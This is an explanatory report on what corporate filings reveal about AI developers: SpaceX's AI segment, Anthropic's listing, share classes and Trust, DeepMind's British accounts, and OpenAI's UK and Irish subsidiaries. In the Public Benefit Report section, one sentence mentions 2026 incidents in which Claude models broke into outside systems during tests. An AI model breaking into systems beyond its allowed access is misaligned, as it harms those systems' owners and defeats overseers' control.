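Like Microsoft's filings on OpenAI, the prospectus shows that a private developer cannot count on keeping a large contract with a listed company secret. But these disclosures cover money and computing power. The prospectus's description of the contract does not mention Anthropic's safety tests, which SpaceX's investors had little reason to need.

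### The first quarterly reports

SpaceX published its first results as a listed company on 4 August 2026. In the second quarter, the AI segment had revenue of $2.56 billion and an operating loss of $1.26 billion, and its computing capacity had grown to 1.4 gigawatts from 0.4 a year earlier, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

The quarterly filing was less open about customers than the prospectus had been. SpaceX disclosed that "Customer B" had provided 19.5 per cent of its revenue, but did not name the customer. US accounting rules require a company to report when one customer provides 10 per cent or more of its revenue, but not to identify that customer. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* concluded that the figure pointed to Anthropic.

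The figures support that conclusion. Group revenue was $7.8 billion, according to Fortune's *SpaceX revenue surges 92% to $7.8 billion* (2026), so Customer B paid about $1.5 billion. Anthropic would have owed $2.5 billion for May and June at the full rate, but the prospectus had disclosed a reduced fee for those months. If Customer B was Anthropic, rent from a competitor made up about 60 per cent of the AI segment's revenue.

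By the third quarter SpaceX had renamed the segment "Super Intelligence". On 20 October, less than three weeks after the quarter ended, Gerut (2026) reported in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* that the segment's revenue had nearly tripled to $7.56 billion. The segment now included Grok, X and computing power leased to Anthropic and Google, and the Cursor acquisition had also added revenue. At the full lease rate, Anthropic alone would have paid $3.75 billion, about half the segment's revenue.

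SpaceX as a whole made an operating profit of $2.79 billion that quarter, of which Connectivity earned $2.37 billion. If Space lost money again, as it had in the second quarter, the AI segment must have made a profit. That would be a large change from the losses in the prospectus, but the profit could have come entirely from renting out data centres while Grok continued to lose money.

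## Anthropic: a benefit corporation before and after its stock market listing

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had never published its accounts when SpaceX disclosed the price of their computing contract in May 2026. It had been a privately held Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) since 2021. Under section 366, it had to give its stockholders a benefit statement at least every two years, but it had to tell the public almost nothing. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by late November the company was listed and worth about $1 trillion. It is the only large AI developer that is both a PBC and listed, so its filings are the best guide to what OpenAI Group would have to publish if it went ahead with an IPO.

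### The private years

Anthropic was never a charity, so it filed no Form 990 that readers could use to track its mission from year to year. The nearest substitute was its certificate of incorporation. Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who follows AI companies' safety commitments, obtained several versions from Delaware and shared them online. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, compared their wording.

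In 2021 Anthropic's stated public benefit was to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". In every later version up to 2024, it was to do so "for the long term benefit of humanity". Willison found these documents much less interesting than OpenAI's, and the change is small. Both versions include the word "responsibly", and neither sets a standard the board could measure. But the clause has more legal weight than the mission statement in a tax return, because it defines the benefit that Anthropic's directors must balance against stockholders' returns. The company can change it only with a stockholder vote and a new filing, and anyone can buy a copy of that filing.

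A certificate sets out the classes of shares and their rights but not who holds them, so outsiders could not work out how votes were divided among Anthropic's investors. It also leaves out private contracts. The most important was the agreement behind the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that Anthropic created to choose part of its board. According to public descriptions, groups of stockholders could enforce the agreement if they had held enough shares for long enough, but the descriptions did not give the number of shares or the length of time. According to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, the trust's terms were still secret on 22 October 2026. Anthropic filed its S-1 publicly four days later.

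If the two-year periods ran from 2021, Anthropic had to give its stockholders benefit statements by 2023 and 2025. None appears to have become public, but Anthropic could lawfully send the statements to stockholders alone, so this does not show that it broke the law.

### The Public Benefit Report

Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), published in October, is the first known public account of the company's progress. The report has five goals, called pillars, and its web page explains each in a sentence. It roughly follows the four elements that Delaware requires in a benefit statement.

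| Required by section 366 | In the report |
|---|---|
| Objectives set by the board | Five pillars: solving the technical problems of AI safety; making safety a universal practice backed by law; strengthening democracy and global stability; expanding prosperity; sharing AI's benefits with everyone |
| Standards for measuring progress | Anthropic's own definition of success |
| Objective facts based on those standards | Examples and figures from Anthropic's work and its partners' |
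| An assessment of success | Twelve pages by Anthropic and two of commentary by the trustees |

The standards look like the weakest part. Anthropic words each pillar as an end state. The first is that people can develop and deploy powerful AI "without severe, irreversible harms". This has no number or deadline, so a reader cannot calculate how far the company has come. Most of the goals also depend on others. Competitors and legislators will largely decide whether safety becomes a universal practice, and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, acknowledges in the foreword that in some areas the company can succeed only with partners.

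Such broad goals are defensible because Anthropic's charter concerns all of humanity, and a narrow target, such as running a certain number of safety tests, would be easy to meet without making anyone safer. But a company can hardly fail to make some progress toward a goal this broad, and the law lets the board decide how much progress is enough.

Amodei promises concrete proof and begins with figures. People defending computer systems used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious security flaws in widely used software. The World Health Organization's Africa office now produces its report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour, instead of up to a day. These are factual claims, and the WHO could confirm or deny the second. They show that Claude is useful, which bears on the pillars about prosperity and shared benefits. Evidence for the first pillar would have to show, for example, how often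 the models behave unsafely and whether that is improving.

No law required an outsider to check any of this, and the report's contents page lists no auditor's statement. The trustees' commentary comes closest to an independent view, though it is not an audit. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic's success, but their Trust elects several of the directors whose work the report covers. Nevada law would at least have required Anthropic to assess itself against a standard set by an independent body.

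The foreword focuses on successes. One of its more troubling figures is that only 1,762 of the more than 6,000 women who came for prenatal care in Burkina Faso gave birth with a health worker present. Claude helped reveal this failing, which was the health system's and not Anthropic's. Readers can judge how candidly the company treats its own failures by comparing the chapter on technical safety with the 2026 incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during tests.

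Amodei writes that Anthropic will publish the report every year, a promise that goes beyond what section 366 requires. OpenAI Group, by contrast, must publish its annual report under its agreement with California. Anthropic could make its promise binding by writing it into its certificate or bylaws. Both documents are now on EDGAR, so anyone can check whether it has.

Anthropic chose a less transparent form than a charity for its giving. In *Investing in the public benefit*, published on 18 October, Anthropic (2026) committed 5 per cent of its shares, subject to stockholder approval, to a new Public Benefit Fund. The stake would be worth about $50 billion if the company were worth $1 trillion. The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic said it chose this form for flexibility, because the fund might pay groups of people directly as well as donate to nonprofits.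 Such a company does not file its own Form 990, so the public will have no list of its grants, like the one in the return of OpenAI's nonprofit, unless Anthropic publishes one.

### From draft to trading

Anthropic submitted a draft S-1 to the SEC on 1 June 2026 and published a short notice that day, which gave neither a price nor a number of shares (Anthropic, 2026). It published the notice under the SEC's Rule 135, which lets a company announce a planned offering but strictly limits what the notice can include. Slashdot's *Anthropic Files to Go Public*, quoting CNBC, noted that the submission did not commit Anthropic to a timetable.

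The SEC does not limit how long a draft can stay private, but the company must publish it at least 15 days before the road show. Anthropic published its draft on 26 October and began its road show 15 days later, on 10 November, according to Anthropic's *Announcements*.

| Date in 2026 | Step | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Draft S-1 submitted | That a draft existed |
| 26 October | Public S-1 | Results to 30 June, contracts, voting terms |
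| 2 November | Amendment No. 1 | Third-quarter results, total commitments, new safety text |
| 10 November | Road show | The start of the sales pitch to investors |
| 17 November | Amendment No. 3 | An offer of 825 million shares at $70 to $78 |
| 19 November | First day of trading | The market price |

The draft stayed private for 147 days, three times as long as SpaceX's. The public then had 24 days to read a prospectus of more than 330 pages before trading began. The third-quarter results were available for only 17 of those days.

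Some critics accused Anthropic of hiding those results, because the October filing stopped at 30 June. Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who writes mainly about AI, rejects the charge in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He argues that 26 days after the end of a quarter was too soon to prepare accounts to the standard of an S-1, and he correctly expected them in the next amendment.

Readers of the October filing could also have misjudged the size of the offering. Its fee table listed a maximum of $1 billion, a placeholder used only to calculate the registration fee. At the price range in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the shares on offer were worth about $58 billion to $64 billion.

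The SEC publishes its staff's comments on a registration statement, and the company's replies, no earlier than 20 business days after the registration takes effect. If Anthropic's registration took effect the day before trading began, these letters could appear from about 17 December. They would show whether SEC staff asked for more about safety, and readers could compare the public drafts to see what Anthropic changed in response.

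### The first published accounts

The figures for 2026 come from Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026), which analyses the amendment of 2 November. Rijo gives results for the first half and the second quarter, so the first-quarter results are the difference between the two.

| 2026 | Revenue, $ million | Operating profit or loss, $ million |
|---|---|---|
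| First quarter | 4,731 | −1,667 |
| Second quarter | 11,555 | 974 |
| Third quarter | 16,956 | −567 |

Revenue therefore grew by 144 per cent in the second quarter and 47 per cent in the third. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives the same rates.

Anthropic's net loss was far larger, at $80.7 billion for the first half and $23.3 billion for the third quarter. Most of it came from convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares. As Anthropic's value rose, it owed the noteholders more, and it had to record the increase as a loss even though it paid out no cash. Anyone who estimated the company's financial health from its net loss alone, as outsiders have to do with OpenAI, would have been badly wrong.

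The filing also allows a rare check on leaked figures. Before the amendment, Bloomberg had reported third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11 per cent, according to Mowshowitz. The revenue figure was within 1 per cent of the filed one, which shows that a leak of a simple total can be very accurate. Anthropic put the margin at 15 per cent, leaving out stock-based pay and the cost of matching employees' donations. The leaked margin may have left out fewer costs, but an adjusted figure means little without its definition. OpenAI's leaked revenue raised a similar problem.

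The third-quarter accounts are unaudited. The audited statements in a registration statement cover past full years. Anthropic's exhibits include consents from two auditors and a letter from a former one. A company that changes its auditor must disclose any serious disagreement with the outgoing firm, and that firm must write to the SEC saying whether it agrees with what the company disclosed. An outsider would probably never learn that a private company had changed its auditor.

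### Commitments and contracts

Anthropic left the total of its purchase commitments and leases blank in its October filing. Mowshowitz put its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. A week later Anthropic gave the total as about $895.4 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. The total includes $121.3 billion for Google's cloud and equals about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate.

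Such a total is hard to find any other way. SpaceX's prospectus had disclosed one of Anthropic's contracts because the contract mattered to SpaceX, but no supplier has a reason to add up the others.

*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reviews the 33 exhibits filed with the registration statement. Under one agreement, Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion in notes instead of cash as rent for chips. The notes normally carry 9 per cent interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt instead of paying. Other exhibits cap Amazon's stake at 12 per cent and let Google tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets.

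Anthropic blacked out large parts of these contracts. An SEC rule lets a company omit terms from a material contract if they are not material and the company treats them as private or confidential. The company decides this itself, though SEC staff can ask it to justify the omission. Anthropic withheld terms including chip prices and the revenue targets tied to Google's money. Investors know that $30 billion could depend on meeting targets, but not how close Anthropic is to meeting them. Anthropic may have good commercial reasons for keeping the targets from its competitors, but it is harder to see why a reasonable investor would consider them unimportant.

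### The founders and the Trust

The exhibits also include the agreements governing the Trust and the founders' company, so readers no longer have to rely on summaries. The cover page of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists five classes of shares.

| Class | Holder | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other investors | One per share |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires |
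| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects the Class T directors |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 per cent of the total on general matters |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |

The Class F holding is a single share with no right to profits. Its 50.1 per cent is fixed, so the founders keep a majority even if they sell all their other shares or the company issues millions of new ones.

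The Trust fills three of the seven board seats on its own, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* explains (Ortutay, 2026). Stockholders elect another three, and the founders have most of those votes. The Trust nominates the seventh director, who could break a tie, but it needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that person, and Ortutay expects the founders to control the committee. On the cover, Anthropic states that the Trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the board. Bilanz therefore counted four of the seven seats as the Trust's, but the word "generally" allows for an exception for the seventh director.

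Neither side can therefore fill a majority of the board alone. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told Ortutay that the Trust cannot decide the company's everyday business. Trustees who disagreed with the directors would have to try to remove them, and might not be able to remove a majority. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees vote with them, and that the Trust would run the company only once enough founders had left. Employees lose their Class E shares if they join a competitor.

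Public stockholders cannot elect any director against the founders' wishes. This weakens the main argument for Delaware's benefit statement, which is that it goes to the people who can act on it.

### What Anthropic told investors about safety

Anthropic mentions existential risk in its risk factors, the danger that AI could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's future. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta do not mention in theirs that developers could lose control of an AI system.

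Mowshowitz still considers the filing too mild. He writes that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, so that nobody seems responsible for it. He says Anthropic treats alignment, or making models pursue what their developers intend, mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. He thinks the company wants to claim a grand mission while sounding like a normal business, and is "downplaying the danger quite a lot". He also thinks it understates how much it would pay for safety.

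The company's lawyers could reply that a risk factor is supposed to describe harm to an investment, and that a catastrophe for humanity is hard to describe that way. That explains why the passages are short, but it is a weaker defence for Anthropic than for Alphabet, because Anthropic cites its concern for safety as a reason for its unusual share structure, and the first goal in its benefit report is to avoid severe and irreversible harms. Investors can reasonably expect it to explain how likely it thinks those harms are.

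Five days after Mowshowitz wrote, Anthropic added a more specific warning about its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework that calls for stronger safeguards as models become more capable. Anthropic wrote in the amendment that, based on internal estimates and expectations for future models, it "may imminently meet" the policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". This means its models may soon speed up AI research enough to trigger extra safety rules.

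This partly answers the criticism. The new text describes the company's present expectations, not just something that "could" happen one day, and the ban on misleading investors applies to it. It is much more informative than a typical risk factor, but it covers the speed of progress, not how dangerous that speed might be.

The warning matters even more given the business plan. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic stakes its future in the filing on "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and claims that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. The same development is therefore both the company's main commercial hope and a trigger for its safety rules. He also concludes from the filing that Anthropic will not slow the most advanced AI development unless the rest of the industry does too.

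### What Anthropic must publish next

Anthropic has had continuing disclosure duties since it listed. Directors and senior officers of a listed company must report most trades in its shares within two business days. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, reported in *SEC Form 4* (2026) that on 27 November he bought 830,000 shares under options at $1.30 each and sold them all for $90 to $92 each, which brought in about $75 million. OpenAI's leaders don't have to publish such reports while their company is private.

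The first periodic reports are still some way off. Anthropic's cover pages describe it as a "non-accelerated filer", a category that gets more time, and a newly listed company stays in it at first whatever its size. Under the current rules, and assuming that Anthropic's financial year is the calendar year, the dates are these:

| Report | Due | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Form 8-K | Usually within four business days of a listed event | None |
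| Form 10-K for 2026 | 31 March 2027 | Audit of the accounts |
| Form 10-Q for January to March 2027 | 17 May 2027 | Light review |
| Form 10-K for 2027 | 29 February 2028 | Audit of the accounts and of the controls behind them |

Anthropic does not have to file a 10-Q for the third quarter of 2026 because the prospectus already covered it. Nearly five months could therefore pass after the amendment of 2 November before Anthropic has to publish accounts again. It will probably release its yearly results sooner, as most listed companies do, but a press release does not have to update the risk factors. The last row assumes that Anthropic will be a "large accelerated filer" by then, which is almost certain for a company of its value.

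Gadinis expects listing to bring "a lot more information", because many people will ask questions and the company will want to earn investors' trust by answering them. He thinks this could be as powerful as the mechanisms in Anthropic's corporate structure. His claim that many people will ask questions is convincing for finances, since investors and analysts will question the company every quarter. Anthropic also depends on one family of models, so a serious failure is more likely to be material to Anthropic than to Alphabet.

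SpaceX's example suggests that a company may disclose less once it is listed. Its prospectus named Anthropic as a customer, but its first quarterly report referred only to "Customer B". A company about to sell shares has an unusually strong reason to be open, and that reason weakens once it has the money. Investors also ask about what affects the share price, and safety test results may not affect it.

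### The benefit statement after listing

Anthropic's listing widened the group of people entitled to a benefit statement under Section 366, although the section itself did not change. While the company was private, an outsider could not simply buy a share. In late November a share cost about $90, and anyone who bought one, including a journalist, campaigner or competitor, became a stockholder to whom Anthropic owes its next statement.

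Most small investors hold their shares through a broker, whose nominee is the stockholder on the company's register. Companies normally pass documents on through brokers, so small investors should still receive the statement. Anthropic could hardly keep the statement private after sending it to so many people. Regulation FD can also require a listed company to publish material information that it gives to stockholders who are likely to trade on it.

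Someone who buys a share today may also be able to obtain any benefit statement Anthropic sent to stockholders in 2025. Delaware law lets stockholders with a proper purpose inspect certain company records, including communications sent to stockholders generally in the past three years. A journalist's curiosity would probably not count as a proper purpose, but investigating whether directors had neglected the public benefit might, if the stockholder had some evidence of it.

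Listing also lowered the shareholding needed to sue over the directors' duty to balance profit and the public benefit. Before, shareholders needed 2 per cent of Anthropic between them, which would cost $20 billion if the company were valued at $1 trillion. Now that it is on a national exchange, they need only $2 million worth of shares between them, or about 22,000 shares at $90 each. The directors would still have wide discretion over how to strike the balance.

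If the October report counts as a benefit statement, Anthropic must give stockholders the next one by October 2028. It has promised to publish another report a year before that.

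## Google DeepMind's British accounts and other European company filings

Google DeepMind began as a British start-up, and the company behind it, DeepMind Technologies Limited, still files accounts at Companies House even though Alphabet owns all of it. Alphabet does not report the laboratory as a segment, so these accounts are the nearest thing to separate figures for it. Anthropic published no accounts until it prepared to sell shares to the public, but a British company of its size would have had to file them every year.

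### Why a wholly owned company must file accounts

Because of limited liability, a British company's suppliers, lenders and landlords can normally claim only against the company's own assets, however rich its parent is. Public accounts let them see what those assets are. An unlimited company can often avoid filing accounts because its owners are liable for its debts.

Creditors can learn from DeepMind's 2024 accounts that Google LLC, one of its parent companies, promised in writing to support it financially for at least 12 months after the directors approved the accounts. Google made that promise to DeepMind, so a supplier with an unpaid invoice probably could not enforce it.

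A large British company must file:

- a strategic report on its business, its main risks and how its directors considered employees, suppliers and others
- a directors' report, which covers matters such as donations and energy use
- an audited profit and loss account and balance sheet
- notes with the average number of employees, their cost, and the directors' pay, including the highest-paid director's share if the total is £200,000 or more
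- the name of its ultimate parent company.

Companies House also keeps a register of controlling owners, generally anyone with more than 25 per cent of a company's shares or votes. The register may name only the next company up the ownership chain. CorpSignals' *Deepmind Technologies Limited*, a copy of the register data, lists the controlling owner as DeepMind Holdings Limited, another British company. A reader has to open the accounts to learn that Alphabet is at the top of the chain.

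A private company has nine months from the end of its financial year to file its accounts. Companies House's *Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED (07386350)* gives 30 September 2025 as the deadline for the 2024 accounts, so a payment made in January 2024 could stay out of public view for almost 21 months. A company that files more than six months late pays a £1,500 penalty, which is trivial for a large group, but its directors also commit a criminal offence.

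Several exemptions reduce what a subsidiary must file. A small company can leave its profit and loss account off the public register. A subsidiary can skip its audit if a British parent guarantees its debts, though an American parent's guarantee does not count. DeepMind is too large for the small-company rules, but it uses a reduced set of accounting standards for members of a group. It therefore publishes no cash flow statement and no list of its dealings with other companies that Alphabet wholly owns.

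### DeepMind's figures for 2024

The main figures in DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 are these:

| £ million | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Turnover | 1,526.9 | 1,325.4 |
| Administration expenses | 1,390.6 | 1,114.3 |
| Staff and related costs, within those expenses | 826.2 | 1,011.9 |
| Operating profit | 136.2 | 217.2 |
| Profit after tax | 112.9 | 173.9 |
| Dividend to parent | 175.0 | 0 |
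| Average number of employees | Not given | Not given |
| Highest-paid director | Not given | Not given |

Turnover had grown rapidly the year before the fall, from £1,081 million in 2022, according to the previous accounts, DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2024). The accounts for 2025 were due by 30 September 2026 and will appear on the same page of the register.

DeepMind does not report a headcount because it has no employees of its own. Other Alphabet companies employ its workforce and charge it for their time, and the law requires a company to report only the number of staff who have contracts with the company itself. FutureSearch, a forecasting firm, found that none of DeepMind's accounts from 2019 to 2024 gave an average number of employees. City AM reported that the accounts of Google UK, another British subsidiary, listed an average of 7,029 staff in 2024,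 down from 7,422, but that figure does not show how many worked for DeepMind.

The accounts are equally uninformative about the pay of the laboratory's leaders. DeepMind Technologies had two directors, Kenneth Yi and Valentine Bohan. Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (2026) names Koray Kavukcuoglu as head of the laboratory, but he was not a director. The law on directors' pay applies to members of a company's board, and a group can run a laboratory through people who are not on the board. The auditor, Ernst & Young, had to report any legally required disclosures about directors' pay that were missing, and it reported none.

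### A profit that depends on transfer pricing

DeepMind's turnover comes from other Alphabet companies, which pay it for research and development. The price one company in a group charges another is called a transfer price. Tax authorities generally expect it to match what two independent companies would have agreed, because otherwise a group could move its profits to whichever country taxed them least.

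DeepMind sets its fees by adding a margin to its costs, so its profit does not measure commercial success. If its research cost £100 million and the margin were 10 per cent, it would charge £110 million and make a profit of £10 million, whether or not the research led to a product that earned Google billions.

DeepMind's turnover fell by 13 per cent between 2023 and 2024, but its profit after tax rose by 54 per cent. Its turnover exceeded its administration expenses by 9.8 per cent in 2023 and by 18.9 per cent in 2024. Had that percentage stayed the same, its operating profit in 2024 would have been about £102 million lower.

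DeepMind did not explain the difference, but a change in its mix of costs could account for much of it. Staff and related costs rose by £186 million, while all other administration expenses fell from £564 million to £102 million. If DeepMind had passed on some of those other costs with little or no margin, its average margin would have risen when they fell. As a percentage of staff costs alone, the surplus rose much less, from 16.5 to 20.9 per cent.

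The margin does affect how much tax the group owes in Britain. At the 25 per cent rate, an extra £102 million of profit means about £25 million more in tax, before any relief for past losses. DeepMind disclosed that tax authorities were reviewing some earlier years but withheld the details, saying that publishing them would seriously harm its position. Accounting standards allow this only in extremely rare cases.

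Ernst & Young treated the charges between group companies as an area where managers might manipulate the accounts. It reviewed DeepMind's transfer pricing policy and tested the calculations. This gives readers good reason to trust that DeepMind applied the policy as written, but this kind of audit does not assess what the research was worth.

Journalists have been sceptical of DeepMind's profits since the first one. ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit* reported from the accounts for 2020 that the company made £43.8 million after years of losses, while its turnover more than tripled, from £265.5 million to £826.2 million. DeepMind gave no specific reason for the jump, and ITPro mentioned a suggestion of "creative accounting". That phrase is too strong, since corporate groups routinely and lawfully charge their own members for research, but ITPro was right to look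 at where the revenue came from before treating the profit as a business success.

Unlike DeepMind, Google's main Irish subsidiary sells to outside customers. The Irish Times' *Google Ireland revenue rises on higher search use* (2026) put its turnover at €95.1 billion, almost 10 per cent more than the year before. That increase is some evidence about demand for Google's services, whereas an increase in DeepMind's turnover may show only that Google assigned it more costs.

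### What DeepMind's accounts leave out

The accounts cover only one legal entity, the British company, but Google DeepMind is a worldwide laboratory. In 2023 Alphabet merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. The merger changed who worked together on Google's models, but DeepMind reported that it had no effect on the British company's operations. Researchers in California can work on the same model as colleagues in London without the British company's accounts including the cost of their work.

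Most of the computing also seems to be elsewhere. At the end of 2024, DeepMind's equipment and furniture had a book value of £176,000, and its computer equipment had a book value of zero. It used 7.4 million kilowatt-hours of electricity and heating during the year. That is an average of about 0.84 megawatts, enough for offices but far too little to train a leading model. SpaceX's AI segment had 1.4 gigawatts of computing capacity in mid-2026, more than 1,600 times as much. DeepMind may have paid for some computing through charges from other Alphabet companies, but it does not list these charges separately.

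Another British disclosure shows how little DeepMind buys directly. Large companies must report twice a year on how quickly they pay suppliers, and DeepMind's *Published reports* (2026) cover January to June 2026. In those six months, DeepMind paid invoices worth about £15 million, taking 43 days on average. This is very small compared with its annual expenses of £1.1 billion, even allowing for the different years and for contracts that the rules exclude. DeepMind filed the report unusually promptly, on 28 July, but the report contains no information about research.

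A reader therefore cannot use the British accounts to fill the gap in Alphabet's. DeepMind's expenses for 2024 were roughly $1.4 billion, about 13 per cent of the costs that Alphabet reported for its Alphabet-level activities that year. But Alphabet does not disclose whether it records all of DeepMind's costs in that category.

The accounts contain almost nothing about the safety of the models. British law required DeepMind to describe the main risks to the company, and its strategic report listed three: competition in a changing market, new laws, and the possibility that other Alphabet companies would fail to attract and keep talented staff. The directors evidently did not consider a dangerous model a main risk. DeepMind described its mission as building AI "responsibly to benefit humanity", but gave no test results, safety budget or account of any incident.

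Large companies must also explain how their directors weighed the interests of people affected by the business. DeepMind also published this statement on Alphabet's website. Managers send information about research collaborations and legal compliance to Alphabet's board, and DeepMind's directors then see it too. This suggests that Alphabet makes important decisions about DeepMind, although the statement describes no particular decision.

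The accounts also do not show how Google uses the research. DeepMind did not break down its turnover, so readers cannot see which Google companies paid for its work, how much each paid or which products benefited.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's British subsidiaries

OpenAI's British subsidiary has its own employees, so its accounts disclose more about staff than DeepMind's do. The amount it published changed sharply as it grew.

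OpenAI UK filed "small" company accounts for 2024, according to Endole, a company data service, although the subsidiary's turnover that year later proved to be £79.2 million. At the time, a small company had to stay within two of three limits: £10.2 million of turnover, £5.1 million of assets and 50 employees. An established company normally loses its small status only after exceeding the limits for two years in a row, and 2024 was probably OpenAI UK's first year above them, since it was still tiny in 2023.

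Journalists therefore had little information to work with. City AM's article *OpenAI* reported that OpenAI UK had current assets of £56.2 million at the end of 2024, including £42.4 million in the bank. The headline referred to soaring "earnings", but a bank balance is not a measure of earnings. OpenAI UK also owed £39.8 million to other companies in its group, so much of the cash may have been money that OpenAI had advanced to it.

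The accounts for 2025 were much fuller. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) reported on 15 October that turnover had reached £293 million. The company had an average of 110 employees and staff costs of £258 million, including £168 million in share awards and £87.3 million in wages and salaries. It reported research and development costs of £117.8 million, up from £48.2 million, and charged that work to its parent.

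The average cost of £2.3 million per employee is calculated correctly but is a poor guide to a typical year's pay. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary says in its accounts that OpenAI records the cost of some share awards only once it considers that a performance condition will probably be met. If the British awards work the same way, the 2025 charge could include rewards for work in earlier years. The wages figure, about £794,000 per person, avoids the uncertainty about share awards, but both averages hide differences between jobs such as research and sales.

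Anthropic has to meet the same duties for any company it incorporates in Britain. Its stock market listing does not exempt it from them, and its worldwide accounts do not show what a particular subsidiary earned or paid its staff. A search for "Anthropic" could miss a subsidiary with a different name; the lists of subsidiaries in SEC filings can help, though they may omit minor ones.

### OpenAI's Irish subsidiary

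Irish law also lets small companies file less. OpenAI Ireland's *Abridged Financial Statements* for 2024 include a balance sheet and some notes but no profit and loss account. Deloitte audited the full accounts and confirmed that the company was entitled to file the shorter version. Anyone can read a free copy in the German parliament's lobby register, where organisations that try to influence German politics publish information about themselves.

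OpenAI Ireland had 17 employees on average, up from three in 2023, and paid its directors €100,000 for serving on the board. Its assets came to about €129 million, far above the Irish limit for a small company, but it could still qualify as small through its staff numbers and turnover. Although very large sums pass through the company, its turnover was probably low because it sells to customers as an agent and counts only its own share of each sale as revenue. Its parent also covers its costs and pays it a margin.

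OpenAI Ireland did not have to state its profit directly, but its balance sheet shows that its accumulated profits rose from €36,450 to €441,962. If it paid no dividend, its profit for the year was €405,512.

It also owed €27 million in value-added tax (VAT), the European sales tax. Standard VAT rates in the European Union range from 17 to 27 per cent, so the company had yet to pay the tax on roughly €100 million to €159 million of sales. Its sales for the full year may have been higher. The estimate also leaves out most sales to businesses in other EU countries, because those customers usually account for the VAT themselves. Even so, the business appears much larger than one would guess from its profit of €405,512.

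Irish companies can file their accounts later than British ones. A company's annual return date can fall up to nine months after its financial year ends, and it then has another 56 days to file the return with its accounts, so accounts for a calendar year may not appear until late November. The Irish Times published its report on Google's subsidiary on 26 November.

### Mistral and French confidentiality

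Mistral AI, the Paris developer of the Mistral models, is the parent company of its own group rather than a subsidiary of an American one. Its accounts should be more useful than DeepMind's for judging commercial success, because its revenue comes from outside customers. A French company of its type must file its accounts within a month of their approval, or two months if it files online. Accounts that are public are available free on the national business register.

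French law lets smaller companies keep some of this information confidential. The smallest can withhold their accounts entirely, and small companies can withhold the income statement, which shows revenue and profit. Medium-sized companies can publish a shortened balance sheet and notes. The authorities still receive the full accounts.

Whether Mistral can use these options depends on its size. A company is medium-sized if it stays within two of three limits: €25 million of assets, €50 million of turnover and 250 employees. Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, which puts its assets far above the limit, and it almost certainly has more than 250 employees. As in Britain, a company's category normally changes only after two years, so Mistral could probably have withheld its income statement at first but should lose the right to confidentiality as it grows. The fine for failing to file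 is only €1,500, so a company willing to break the law could easily afford to keep its accounts secret.

### British plans to end the small-company exemption

The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 would require small British companies to file their profit and loss accounts on the public register, and would end their option to file abridged accounts. The government planned to bring in these changes in April 2027, but put the plan under review after businesses objected to the cost. Small companies can therefore still withhold this information.

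The argument for the exemption is strongest for a family business, whose competitors and customers could work out its profit margins from a published account, and weaker for a subsidiary of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. If the new rule had applied to OpenAI UK's accounts for 2024, the public would have learned of its £79.2 million turnover about a year earlier.

Since November 2025, under another part of the Act, Companies House has required new directors to verify their identity. It gave existing directors a year to do the same. This makes it harder to register a company under a false name, but it adds no information to the accounts.

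## Private start-ups in the United States and China

A private start-up in the United States does not have to publish accounts, though even a small British company does. Two such American start-ups are Safe Superintelligence (SSI) and Thinking Machines Lab, both founded by former leaders of OpenAI. Investors have valued each at more than $10 billion, yet most of what outsiders know about their finances comes from unnamed sources. In China, DeepSeek discloses almost as little, while its competitors Zhipu and MiniMax published full accounts to list in Hong Kong.

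### What an American start-up must file

Most large start-ups incorporate in Delaware, and many AI developers work in California. Such a company leaves four main documents on the public record.

| Document | Where to find it | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate of incorporation | Delaware, for a fee | Legal form, classes of shares and their rights | Who owns the shares |
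| Delaware annual report | Delaware, for a fee | Directors and one officer | Owners, accounts |
| California Statement of Information | California's business register, free | Address and top officers | Owners, accounts |
| Form D | The SEC's EDGAR website, free | Amount raised, number of investors, officers and directors | Valuation, investors' names, accounts |

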